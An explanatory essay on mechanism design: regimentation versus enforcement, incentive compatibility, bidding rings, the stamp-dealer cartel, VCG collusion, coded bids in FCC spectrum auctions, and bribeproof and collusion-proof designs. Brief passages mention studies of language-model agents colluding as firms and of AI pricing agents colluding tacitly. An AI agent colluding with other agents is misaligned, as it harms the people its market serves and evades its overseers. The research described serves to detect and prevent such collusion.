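# Can a multi-agent mechanism make defection impossible, or only costly?

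## The difference between forbidding an act and making it unprofitable

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. Mechanism design, a branch of economics that grew out of it, starts from a desired outcome, such as an efficient sale or a fair division of costs, and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Economists call the participants agents, whether they are people, firms or computer programs. An agent, or a group of agents, defects by doing something that benefits itself at the expense of the outcome the designer wants.

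A designer can prevent defection by making it impossible or only unprofitable. While either method works, nobody defects, so the two look the same from outside. They differ once someone offers an agent money to defect, because a large enough bribe can make defection profitable if it is still possible.

### One dilemma, repaired twice

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below measure how much each agent values the result, with A's listed first.

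| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good for an agent as any other, whatever the other agents do. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Their pair of choices is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

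A fine of 3 for defecting makes cooperation the dominant strategy. Against a cooperating partner, defecting now yields 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a defecting partner, it yields 1 − 3 = −2, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Both agents therefore cooperate and get 3. Deleting the defecting move instead removes the bottom row and the right-hand column, leaving one cell, in which both agents again get 3.

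Suppose next that an outsider who would profit from a breakdown offers A a bribe to defect. In the game with the fine, any bribe above 1 is enough if A expects B to cooperate, and any bribe above 2 makes defecting dominant again. More generally, with a fine of *f*, the bribe has to exceed *f* − 2 if B cooperates and *f* − 1 if B defects, so a large enough bribe can overcome any finite fine. In the game with the move deleted, no bribe works because A cannot defect. Still, the outsider won't pay more than the defection is worth to them, so a large enough fine may work as well as deletion for years, until the stakes go up.

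Deterrence also depends on how often the fine is imposed. If defectors expect to pay a fine of 3 only half the time, it takes away 1.5 on average, so defecting on a cooperator brings 3.5 and is profitable again. In *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, Bench-Capon points out that speeding often goes undetected, so the authority has to set the penalty higher than it would if detection were certain.

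The bribe is a side payment, a transfer between agents, separate from the mechanism's own payments, that changes what they want to do within it. The agents in the game can make side payments too. Suppose A and B are sellers who cooperate by keeping the price high and defect by undercutting. Their customers want them to stay in the bottom right-hand corner, where both undercut. Sunstein, in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), notes her observation that it sometimes makes sense for law to keep people in a prisoner's dilemma, as antitrust law does. Antitrust law treats the sellers' agreement to keep prices high as the defection. If they privately agree that whoever undercuts pays the other 3, the same number as before, a lone undercutter ends up with 2, and prices stay high. Such joint action, by some agents for their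 own gain and against the mechanism's purpose, is collusion.

### Incentive compatibility

A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes which moves or messages agents may use and what outcome follows from each combination. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguishes a mechanism from a game. In an election, the mechanism determines the winner from the votes, while the game also includes the voters' preferences about who wins. If those preferences change, the game changes but the mechanism stays the same. A bribe can therefore change how people vote without changing the rules.

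Agents usually know something the designer does not, such as what a painting is worth to them or how much they would pay for a new bridge. Game theorists call this private information the agent's type. The designer would like each agent to report it truthfully, or at least to follow some prescribed behaviour, and a mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent, acting alone, gains by doing anything else. The property comes in two strengths. Write *t* for an agent's true type, *r* for any report it might make instead, *s* for the reports of all the others, and *u* for the agent's payoff given its true type. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires

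*u*(*t*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*r*, *s*) for every *r* and every *s*.

A majority vote between two options meets this condition. A voter's ballot either decides the result, in which case she should cast it for the option she prefers, or makes no difference.

Bayesian incentive compatibility asks for less. It assumes that the other agents report truthfully, and it requires only that truth be best on average, given what the agent believes about their types:

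E[*u*(*t*, *s*)] ≥ E[*u*(*r*, *s*)] for every *r*, where *s* now stands for the others' true types.

Every mechanism that meets the stronger condition also meets the weaker one, but not the other way round. In a mechanism that is only Bayesian incentive compatible, an agent may have reason to lie if it has mistaken beliefs or suspects the others of lying.

Both conditions keep *s* the same on the two sides of the inequality, so they cover only one agent changing its report while everyone else's stays the same. They don't cover a ring of bidders who agree to bid low. Because *r* ranges only over reports the mechanism accepts, they also don't cover someone who breaks into the room where the ballots are kept. The conditions leave out bribes too, so a voter who mildly prefers the park to the car park, and would otherwise have no reason to misvote, could still have one if a developer paid her.

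### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 economics prize for founding the theory of mechanism design, spent his lecture on the moves that the theory leaves out. He approached them through a problem with public goods, such as street lighting, which everyone can use once they exist. In the 1950s Paul Samuelson pointed out that if people pay for a public good according to how much they are willing to give, each of them gains by understating that amount. He guessed that every decentralised scheme would have the same fault. In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard produced a scheme that seemed to avoid it. Each participant names a number within certain limits, and with three or more participants the equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no change could help one person without hurting another.

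Hurwicz denies that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself just because nobody gains by departing from it. That argument rests on the assumptions that players will consider only the strategies the rules permit, and that some machinery exists to gather the information, move the money and deliver the promised outcome. A participant in the Groves–Ledyard scheme who cannot gain by naming a different number might still gain a good deal by naming the equilibrium number and then not paying.

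Hurwicz calls the permitted strategies legal. He adds every feasible strategy that breaks the rules, and calls the game over this larger set the true game. Enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones in the true game. A strict version would require that for every player some legal strategy beats each illegal one, whatever the others do. Hurwicz thinks this requirement is too strong, since a player may do badly by staying honest when everybody else cheats.

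Anyone can change the legal game by deleting the row for defection from the prisoner's dilemma table, but the true game changes only if something in the world stops the agent from defecting.

Hurwicz gives two examples of physical arrangements that need no guard. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington state used to punish an offender by leaving him on an island without a boat, too far out to swim ashore. The island makes escape impossible, but the tyre-slasher only imposes an automatic penalty. It does not stop a driver who is willing to buy new tyres, or one who is fleeing the police and does not care.

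He also calls physical means "perhaps least important". Most rules depend on people to uphold them, and people take bribes. His title takes this problem from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who asked who will guard the guardians. A second set of guards needs a third, and so on. Hurwicz considers this too gloomy. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, refuse bribes on principle and have the power to discipline those who take them. Voters can throw out a corrupt supervisor. Self-interest alone is sometimes enough, as when higher judicial officials advanced their own careers by setting up a sting on an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors. He also describes a closed circle, in which one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

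If being watched makes guards behave honestly, arranging them in a circle to watch one another removes the need for more guards to watch them. But three guards who can all see one another are also in a good position to collude and split the treasure.

### Regimentation and enforcement

Computer scientists who build systems of many interacting programs draw the same distinction, because a programmer can often decide which actions are possible. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, credits Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with introducing it to this field. Regimentation means building a system so that no agent can carry out the forbidden act in it. Enforcement means leaving the act possible but detecting and punishing it so that it is unprofitable. Which one a designer can use depends on where the act takes place. A bank's software can guarantee that no account is overdrawn, as Noriega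 and colleagues observe, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, models both approaches as changes to a game tree, where each branch is a move and each endpoint has payoffs. Some positions in the tree count as violations. To regiment a norm, the designer removes the branches that lead to those positions, which makes violation impossible. To enforce it, the designer keeps every branch but changes the payoffs so that some lawful outcome is worth more to the agent than any violation. The agent can then still violate the norm, but it would be irrational to do so. Fines and side payments both change these payoffs, which I think is the clearest explanation of why one can cancel the other.

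Changing the payoffs deters defection only if punishment reliably follows, and usually somebody has to carry it out. When Grossi and colleagues add an enforcer to the tree, the enforcer can choose whether to punish, so it needs norms too, and those norms need implementing in turn. This regress ends only at a level where every norm is either regimented or automatically enforced, which is a stricter answer than Hurwicz's. They also report a proposal by Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre, similar to the circle of guards, that the regress stops if enforcers control each other and do not cooperate, though the second condition simply assumes that they don't collude.

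Bench-Capon retells a military example from Ullmann-Margalit's book that illustrates the options. Two machine gunners have to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrive. If both stay, they may both survive. If only one runs, he escapes unharmed and the other dies at his post after holding the enemy long enough. If both run, the enemy captures them and wins. Each gunner does better by running, whatever the other does. The army can chain them to their guns, which makes running impossible. It can shoot deserters, which leaves them able to run but makes staying their only chance of survival. Or it can train them to prefer death to dishonour, so that they no longer want to run.

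The soldiers in the original example were mortarmen, and Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, lists the book's alternatives to honour as a high risk of physical harm and discipline backed by punishment. Like the tyre-slasher, a risk of harm discourages fleeing but leaves it possible. Piper objects mainly to honour as a solution, because two purely self-interested agents in a prisoner's dilemma cannot escape it, and giving them different motives removes the dilemma rather than solving it. The objection has some force for a mechanism designer, because Hurwicz treats preferences as given and only the moves and their outcomes as things to design. Yet his own intervenors are people whom honour restrains, and a designer can do a great deal with fines if such guards are incorruptible.

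Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to language models. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies collusion among language-model agents acting as firms, distinguishes regimentation, enforcement, and the revision of norms that fail. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies a pure case of enforcement, in which violations remain possible. Agents can report one another's actions, and a report can lead to an agent's removal, after which that agent earns nothing. Because one agent's gain comes at the others' expense, an agent may also profit from the removal of an innocent rival.

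### What blocking cannot do

Regimentation may not always be the best choice, even for a designer with full control of the software, partly because some norms require an action rather than forbid one. Grossi and colleagues give the example of the duty to return a library book within two weeks, which no library can regiment.

In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) prove that some norms cannot be enforced by blocking violations, even in a fully known system. They study guards, which are functions that take the system's history and return the permitted next states. Ideally, a guard lets no violation through, blocks nothing that complies with the norm, and always leaves the system a permitted next step. The authors call enforcement perfect when the guard allows exactly the runs that comply.

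Their counterexample has two states. From the first, the system can stay put or move to the second, where it remains permanently. The norm is that it must eventually reach the second state, much as a debtor might have to repay a loan that has no deadline. However many days pass without payment, the debtor has violated nothing, because he could still pay the next day. A guard that blocks no compliant conduct must therefore let him delay another day, every day, which allows him never to pay. Foresight does not help, because there is always a possible future in which he pays. The guard could force payment on the first day, but then it would block a debtor who was going to pay on the second.

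A guard cannot enforce such open-ended obligations perfectly, but Alechina and colleagues also show that it can enforce them, where the system allows compliance at all, if it forbids some lawful behaviour as well. A guard can enforce prohibitions perfectly if it can look far enough ahead. In another of their examples, one path leads after three steps to a forbidden state, and the system cannot leave the path once it is on it. A guard that looks only two steps ahead lets the system onto that path and then has no permitted move left to offer. For the simpler prohibitions, the designer can list beforehand the states from which a violation is unavoidable, and the guard then needs to check only one step ahead.

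A deadline helps with the debtor, since "repay by Friday" amounts to a prohibition on reaching Saturday with the debt unpaid. To enforce it, the guard has to remove every move on Friday except paying. This is straightforward in the mathematical model, because the system always moves to some next state and the guard controls which moves are available. Outside the model, doing nothing is usually an option too, and it is hard to remove.

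Making an act impossible also prevents it when an emergency requires it. Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, describes two trains that run in opposite directions and share a narrow tunnel. To prevent a crash, the eastbound train may enter only when the westbound one is well away. If the westbound train gets stuck inside, the only way to bring its passengers out may be for the eastbound train to go in slowly. Its driver can do this if the penalty for entering is a fine, but not if the controls lock to prevent entry.

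### Three senses of "impossible"

A promise that defection will be impossible may mean that the move is unavailable. A chained gunner cannot run away, and a software user cannot select a greyed-out menu option. Bribing the agent to make that move is useless, but bribing whoever can lift the restriction can still work. The agent also keeps every move that nobody thought to remove, so the chained gunner can still stop firing.

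Forbidding a move may instead mean that the move has no effect. The agent acts, and the system checks the result and undoes it if it is forbidden. Grossi and colleagues call the condition that the system checks afterwards a retarded precondition. To regiment a ban on throwing a six, a designer would have to forbid throwing the die at all. With a check afterwards, players can throw freely, and a six does not count. Databases treat conflicting updates similarly. A briber who wants the effect gets nothing for his money if the reversal is complete, but it may not be. One of their examples is a tax rule for people who leave a country. The authorities check three years later whether they have stayed away, and withdraw the consequences of leaving if they have come back. By then the taxpayer may have had three years' use of the money.

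A mechanism may instead leave defection possible but make it unprofitable. Fines and deposits work this way, as do contracts under which one AI agent must compensate another for defecting. Incentive compatibility is a similar claim, but it covers only one agent deviating alone, and only among the listed moves. Such claims depend on getting the payoffs right, including whatever a briber might add and whatever the agent privately wants. Bench-Capon gives the mild example of library fines. A borrower who wants to keep a book another week may be glad to pay, and the library may be glad of the money, in which case the fine is just a charge for a longer loan.

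## Second-price auctions and bidding rings

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids for an item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in this format. This is the stronger form of incentive compatibility, but two bidders who can pay each other can still profit by colluding to bid untruthfully.

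In a second-price auction, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. Suppose the item is worth *v* to a bidder, and the highest bid from anyone else is *m*. If she wins, she pays *m* and gains *v* − *m*. If she loses, she gains nothing. Her own bid affects only whether she wins, because someone else's bid sets the price. When *v* is above *m*, winning is profitable, and a bid of *v* wins. When *v* is below *m*, winning would cost her money, and a bid of *v* loses. When the two are equal, she gains nothing either way.

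The proof takes *m* as given, but bidders who talk to each other before the auction can change it.

### A ring of two

Three bidders value an item at 100, 80 and 50. If all of them bid truthfully, the first wins, pays 80 and gains 20. Now suppose the first two form a group, called a bidding ring, and agree that the second will stay out. The first still bids 100 and wins, but pays only 50 because that is now the second-highest bid. If they split the 30 saved equally, the first gains 100 − 50 − 15 = 35 instead of 20, and the second gains 15 instead of nothing. The seller receives 30 less.

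Neither bidder has broken a rule of the auction, because a low bid is legal and the payment of 15 takes place outside the mechanism. Any positive payment would give the second bidder a reason to bid low, since he was going to lose anyway and loses nothing by doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fine, a bribe worked only if it exceeded a certain size.

Whether the ring has defected depends on what the designer wanted. The ring does no damage if the designer only wanted the item to go to the person who values it most, since the first bidder wins with or without the ring. But if the designer also wanted the seller to get a competitive price, the ring costs the seller 30.

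### Why the ring holds together

A second-price auction removes most of the incentive for members of a bidding ring to cheat each other. Suppose the second bidder accepts the deal and then bids anyway. The first bidder has still bid 100, so if he bids 90 he loses, and if he bids 101 he wins but pays 100 for an item worth 80 to him. Either bid can spoil the deal for her, but neither benefits him.

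In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so the first bidder can't protect herself by bidding 100. To profit from the ring she has to bid some amount *b* between 50 and 80. The ring saves 80 − *b* compared with a competitive price of about 80. But if her partner secretly bids a fraction more than *b*, he gets the item himself and gains almost 80 − *b*. To keep him loyal she would have to give him everything the ring saves, so she would gain nothing from it.

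Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that cartels are stable in open ascending (English) auctions but not in sealed auctions where the winner pays the highest bid. The English auction resembles the second-price auction because the winner only has to outlast the runner-up. Robinson suggested that this difference in stability may help explain why sellers use sealed high-bid auctions so often. Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988), in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions*, found that the second-price format makes collusion much easier even if the ring's chosen winner isn't the member who values the item most. That makes sense, because the chosen winner can bid high enough to deter her partners from competing and still pay only the best outsider's bid. Marshall and Marx, in *Bidder collusion*, considered ring members who cheat by using shills, stand-ins whose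 bids the ring can't control. Shills made collusion less profitable in first-price auctions but didn't change the results for second-price auctions.

The contrast is weaker when the same bidders meet repeatedly, because a cheat in a first-price auction can then expect retaliation. It was also weaker in a laboratory experiment reported under the same title as Robinson's paper, *Collusion and the choice of auction*. Subjects were about as likely to break a collusive agreement in an English auction as in a first-price one, though cartels that held together paid less in the English auction.

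As Graham and Marshall pointed out in *Collusive Bidder Behavior*, Robinson also took for granted who belongs to the ring and that its members tell each other truthfully what the item is worth to them. Real ring members have good reason to lie, because a dealer who exaggerates his interest can ask for a bigger payment to stand aside. The ring therefore needs its own mechanism to get truthful valuations from its members.

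### The stamp dealers

Such mechanisms usually leave no records, but *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) uses a year of records that the New York Attorney General's department collected from a ring of eleven wholesale stamp dealers. The dealers colluded at auctions, mostly in New York, for 15 to 20 years until 1997. The auctions were English, as one would expect from Robinson's result.

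Before each sale, the dealers held a private auction, called a knockout, by faxing sealed bids to an agent, who was a taxi and limousine driver. The ring paid him $30 an hour plus $50 from each member active in a sale. The highest bidder in the knockout won the right to the lot if the ring bought it. The driver, or another agent he arranged, then usually bid at the real auction, with the winning knockout bid as his limit. Because the agent did the bidding, the ring could easily hold its members to the limit.

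The losers of the knockout received side payments, which the ring settled every quarter. For one lot at Sotheby's in June 1997, dealers A, G, B and J bid $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100 in the knockout, and the ring bought the lot for $6,750. J got nothing because his bid was below that price, so his absence from the auction hadn't lowered it. B's bid was $750 above the purchase price. A kept half of that $750, and G and B received $187.50 each. G's bid was $500 above B's, and A and G split that difference equally. A therefore paid out $625 in total, $437.50 to G and $187.50 to B.

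The ring's knockout auction wasn't incentive compatible. The payment a member received rose with his knockout bid, which gave him a reason to bid more than he thought the stamps were worth. Asker estimates that a dealer who valued a lot at $800 would typically bid $877. Since the winning knockout bid was also the agent's limit, the ring sometimes bought stamps for more than any member thought they were worth. One dealer left the ring in the late 1980s and complained that its prices were inflated.

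This overbidding reduces the harm to sellers but spreads some of it to outside bidders. Asker inferred the dealers' true values from their bids on lots for which two ring members competed in the knockout. In 27% of the auctions the ring won, the seller received less than the competitive price, by 17% on average. Over all the auctions it won, the ring paid about 96% of the competitive price. In up to 19% of them, the seller may have gained because the agent pushed the price above the competitive level. Outside bidders were harmed by losing lots they should have won or overpaying for the ones they did win. Asker estimates that their losses were at least as large as the sellers'.

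In 1919, when rings were still legal in Britain, 81 booksellers colluded at the sale of the Ruxley Lodge library. They paid £3,161 at the auction, and their later knockouts raised another £10,292 among themselves.

The stamp ring was very stable. In its early years it expelled one member for not paying what he owed and another who seemed interested only in collecting side payments. After that, the case records show no member who lost a knockout and then bid anyway. In Hurwicz's terms, the driver was an obvious guard to corrupt, since he saw everyone's bids and could have sold them to a favoured member, but the depositions indicate that he never did.

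The weaker dealers, who rarely wanted the stamps most, took about $22 of the roughly $27 the ring made on an average win. Asker suggests that the stronger dealers put up with this because anyone they threw out could have gone to the antitrust authorities and received immunity. No feature of the auctions stopped the ring, and eventually a dealer who had never belonged to it reported it.

### Losing bidders who pay nothing

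Vickrey's idea extends to sales of several different items, where bidders may want packages. Economists call this version the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, because Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the same idea for public goods. Each bidder reports a value for every package. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner took part.

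For a given bidder, let *V* be the total value, by their own reports, that the other bidders get in the chosen allocation. Let *W* be the most they could have got without him. He pays *W* − *V*. If his package is worth *v* to him, his payoff is

*v* − (*W* − *V*) = (*v* + *V*) − *W*.

His report can't change *W*, which depends only on the others, so he can gain only by raising *v* + *V*. If he reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximises this same sum. No lie can get him more, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. With a single item, *W* is the second-highest bid and *V* is zero, so the mechanism is the same as the second-price auction.

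Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe a form of collusion that works when a Vickrey auction sells several items but would make no sense with one. In their example, a government sells two radio licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair, which is worth $2 billion to it. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and value it at $0.5 billion. If all three bid truthfully, bidder 1 wins and pays $1 billion, the total value of the licences to the other two.

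Now suppose bidders 2 and 3 each bid $2 billion. Their combined $4 billion beats bidder 1, so each gets a licence. Bidder 2 pays the difference between the most value the others could get without it and the value they get with it, as measured by their bids. Without bidder 2, the others could get at most $2 billion, either with the pair going to bidder 1 or with one licence going to bidder 3. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 already gets $2 billion by its own report, so bidder 2 pays nothing. By the same reasoning, neither does bidder 3. Both licences go to the wrong bidders, and the government receives no money for them.

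Neither firm could do this alone. If bidder 2 bids $2 billion while bidder 3 bids truthfully, both still win, but bidder 2 pays 2 − 0.5 = $1.5 billion for a licence worth a third of that. Each firm's inflated bid protects the other from paying. Once both have agreed to inflate their bids, neither gains by returning to a truthful one, and neither has to pay the other. The government can't detect the collusion from the bids, because two firms that really valued a licence at $2 billion would bid the same and also pay nothing.

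One firm can also do this alone by registering under two names. If it values each licence at $0.5 billion, it can bid $2 billion under each name. A rule against collusion wouldn't cover this, since there is only one bidder. To prevent it, the auctioneer would have to know who is behind each name.

The trick works only if bidder 1 wants both licences or nothing. If it were willing to pay $1 billion for either licence on its own, each colluder would have to pay $1 billion, and the plan would lose money. Ausubel and Milgrom show that such plans fail whenever all bidders regard the items as substitutes. If even one bidder doesn't, the plan can work again for some values of the other bidders. The condition also doesn't prevent ordinary rings that bid low, which work with a single item. A designer can't simply adjust the payments either, because under weak assumptions VCG is the only mechanism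 of its kind in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, the outcome is always efficient and losing bidders pay nothing.

### Messages in the last three digits

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has sold most such licences differently, by putting many up at once and letting firms raise their bids in rounds until nobody wanted to bid again on any of them. Everyone could see who had bid what. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied a sale of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bids had to be in whole dollars but often ran into the millions, so the last three digits cost almost nothing and could carry a message, such as the number of a market, which had at most three digits.

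Two firms, USWest and McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59 USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod was the leading bidder at $287,000. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bid was a response to its bidding on Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 but bid again on Rochester. USWest then bid $62,378 in Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod was also leading, and raised its bid for Rochester. McLeod gave up Rochester.

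Only six of the 153 bidders used such signals regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of licences open to firms of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, against $4.34 for everyone else. That difference doesn't show how much signalling cost the government. Prices in markets where a signaller had warned off a rival weren't noticeably lower than Cramton and Schwartz's model predicted. They think this comparison understates the damage, because firms would signal most in the markets they fought over hardest, and because a threat can keep prices low even where nobody has to carry it out. They also stress that their evidence of what the bidders meant is circumstantial.

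In November 1998 the Department of Justice sued three companies, Mercury PCS II, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding, over coded bids. It said the resulting agreements had lowered what the government received for licences in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock. The firms settled without admitting or denying guilt and promised not to divide up markets in future, according to the Los Angeles Times report *3 Wireless Firms Settle Bid-Rigging Suits*.

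The FCC also changed the rules by introducing click-box bidding in later auctions. A firm picks its bid from a short list of fixed increments, at first nine of them. This regimentation prevented one specific move, writing 378 at the end of a bid, because bidders could no longer choose the digits.

The FCC couldn't remove the retaliation itself. Cramton and Schwartz note that when a firm bids against a rival in a market it has shown no interest in, the message is often clear enough without a market number attached. The firms didn't need to meet, and they needed no side payments because each could compensate the other by leaving it a licence. This is tacit collusion, which researchers now also look for among AI agents that set prices. To block it completely, the FCC would have had to hide the bids or restrict where firms could bid, but the auction was designed to allow open bidding on many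 licences at once.

### Bribes and posted prices

A designer might hope for a mechanism in which bribes are never worth paying. James Schummer gave this idea a precise form, which Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2018), in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, set out and build on. A mechanism is bribeproof if no agent can raise the combined payoff of itself and one other agent by misreporting. Write *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ for the payoffs of agents *i* and *j*, given their true types. For every pair, every combination of true types and every false report by *i*, the condition is

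*u*ᵢ(truth) + *u*ⱼ(truth) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*i* lies) + *u*ⱼ(*i* lies).

If bidder *i* could raise the combined payoff of *i* and *j* by lying, *j* could pay *i* to lie and both would come out ahead. A second-price auction doesn't prevent this. If two bidders value the item at 10 and 9 and bid truthfully, the higher bidder wins and pays 9. The higher bidder can pay the other to bid 1 instead, which lowers the price by 8.

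The condition covers only two agents at a time, but Schummer proved that when agents can have a rich enough range of types, the only bribeproof mechanisms are those whose outcome is fixed, whatever anyone reports. Agents have no reason to bribe each other to lie under such a mechanism, because reports don't affect the outcome, but this also makes it useless for finding out who should get the item.

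Suppose a town needs one of two contractors to do a job and pays 15 to whoever does it. Because the payment is fixed, neither can bribe the other to change it. If each contractor's cost is either 10 or 20, one with a cost of 10 wants the job and one with a cost of 20 would rather avoid it, so the town can rely on their reports to choose the cheaper one. (A flat fee to both can cover the loss when both costs are 20.) But if a cost of 14 is also possible, a contractor with that cost would still profit from the job, so he will claim a cost of 10 to take it from a cheaper rival. A fixed payment can separate contractors with costs above it from those with costs below it, but it can't rank those on the same side. To rank them, the town needs payments that depend on the reports, and then one contractor may have a reason to bribe the other to change his report. Mihalák and colleagues show that bribeproof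 mechanisms exist for several problems with two possible costs. For a single job like this one, they can allow a third cost if it exactly equals the payment, but no bribeproof mechanism exists with four possible costs.

Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline call a mechanism *t*-truthful if no group of up to *t* agents can profit by misreporting and paying one another. An ordinary truthful mechanism is 1-truthful. Even *t* = 2 pushes the designer towards posted prices, where each buyer takes or leaves a fixed price. In the ring of two, the second bidder's bid set the first bidder's price, so she was willing to pay him to lower it. To remove every deal of that sort, the seller has to keep each buyer's price and chance of getting the item independent of what others report, which means offering each buyer a posted price. Designers of fee auctions on blockchains have also been drawn towards posted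 prices.

The protection is complete if the seller has a copy for everyone who will pay. If the price is 70, the bidders at 100 and 80 buy, the one at 50 doesn't, and none of them has anything to sell to the others. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) points out that the protection fails when supply is short. If there is only one item at 70 and the seller draws lots among those who want it, the bidders at 100 and 80 each have a one-half chance of winning. If the bidder at 50 also enters, on behalf of the bidder at 100, the pair's chance rises to two-thirds and the honest bidder's falls to one-third. The seller still gets 70, but the honest bidder is worse off, whereas in a second-price auction the ring kept its bids low and outsiders lost nothing.

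Revenue from a posted price also depends on how well the seller guesses what bidders will pay. With one item to sell to the same three bidders, a seller who posts a price of 110 sells nothing, and one who posts 40 earns half of the 80 that a second-price auction would have raised from truthful bids.

### Selling the job to the ring

Che and Kim (2006) give a much more hopeful answer in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*. They prove that, under stated conditions, a designer can do as well against agents who collude as against agents who don't.

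In their example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the supplier knows it. In a second-price auction, the cheaper supplier gets the job and the buyer pays the other's bid, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers don't collude, no mechanism gets the buyer a lower average price. If they do collude, the one with the higher cost bids 1, and the buyer pays 1.

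In Che and Kim's version, the lower bidder still does the job, but the buyer always pays 2/3 to the higher bidder, who then pays the lower bidder what it bid. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost *c* bids 1/2 + *c*/3. If the two suppliers' costs are 0.3 and 0.6, they bid 0.6 and 0.7. The second supplier receives 0.67 from the buyer, pays 0.6 to the first and keeps about 0.07. The first spends 0.3 on the job and keeps 0.3. The suppliers can agree on any bids, but the buyer still pays 2/3. Their combined profit therefore depends only on who does the job, and the lower-cost supplier is already doing it.

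The general method is to "sell the firm" to the agents, so that the designer gets a fixed amount and they keep whatever is left. Che and Kim prove that the agents can't then profitably change the outcome, even though they may want to because the designer's best mechanism is often deliberately inefficient. A reserve price, for example, sometimes leaves an item unsold. Ring members hide their values from one another as well as from the designer, as the stamp dealers' knockout bids showed. Getting them to cooperate on a different outcome would cost the ring more than it has left after paying the designer.

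This is consistent with Schummer's result because his condition is stricter. It must hold for every combination of true types, as if the two partners knew each other's types. Che and Kim's mechanism relies on colluders not knowing each other's types.

The promise depends most heavily on agents signing up before they can begin to collude. Suppose the two suppliers have costs of 0.9 and 0.96. Together they would lose money, because they would receive 2/3 and spend at least 0.9. Without consulting each other, each might still sign up in the hope that the other has a low cost. If they can talk first, both will refuse, and the buyer will have no supplier. Che and Kim acknowledge that suppliers who can collude early may stay out whenever their costs exceed 2/3. The stamp ring had existed for years before most of the sales it exploited, so a seller who offered the dealers a fixed price would have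 been dealing with people who had already talked.

The agents also have to be indifferent to risk and able to pay. The fixed amount moves all the uncertainty from the designer to the agents, and cautious agents will want compensation for bearing it. Some versions also charge an entry fee, which a small firm may not be able to afford. In general, the mechanism is only Bayesian incentive compatible. The figure of 2/3 is derived from the distribution of costs, and the suppliers' bids are right only if they share knowledge of that distribution.

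If only some agents collude, the designer must be able to identify at least two members of the ring, and the mechanism must protect the honest agents from the ring. If agents' types are correlated, as when two suppliers face the same wage rises, the method fails with two agents but usually works with more. When these conditions hold, the designer loses nothing to collusion, though the agents can still collude.

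### Guessing who is colluding

Che and Kim's designer has to know two members of the ring. Kudva and colleagues study an auctioneer who has a guess about all of them. Their mechanism sells identical items to bidders who each want one, and uses a classifier, a program trained on past data to predict which bidders are colluding. The auctioneer sets a single price using the lower bids among the bidders classified as honest. Those bidders are offered the items first, and any left over are offered to the suspected colluders at the same price.

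If the classifier is right about everyone, bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy for every bidder, including ring members. An honest bidder can't lower the price she pays by changing her bid, because the price is at least as high as every bid used to compute it, so a bidder whose bid counts towards the price doesn't win. A colluder's bid affects neither the price nor the number of items left for the ring. The ring can still talk and exchange money, but it gains nothing from false bids.

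When the classifier makes mistakes, honest bidders still do best by bidding truthfully, but the ring may again profit from lying. Kudva and colleagues derive limits on the damage and find that marking an honest bidder as a colluder is worse than missing a colluder. In their simulations, the mechanism performed consistently well under collusion compared with VCG and posted prices, even with simple classifiers. They also found a remedy that needs no classifier, which is to add as many honest bidders as there are colluders. If bidders' values come independently from the same distribution, this brings VCG's expected total value back to at least what the original bidders would have produced without collusion.

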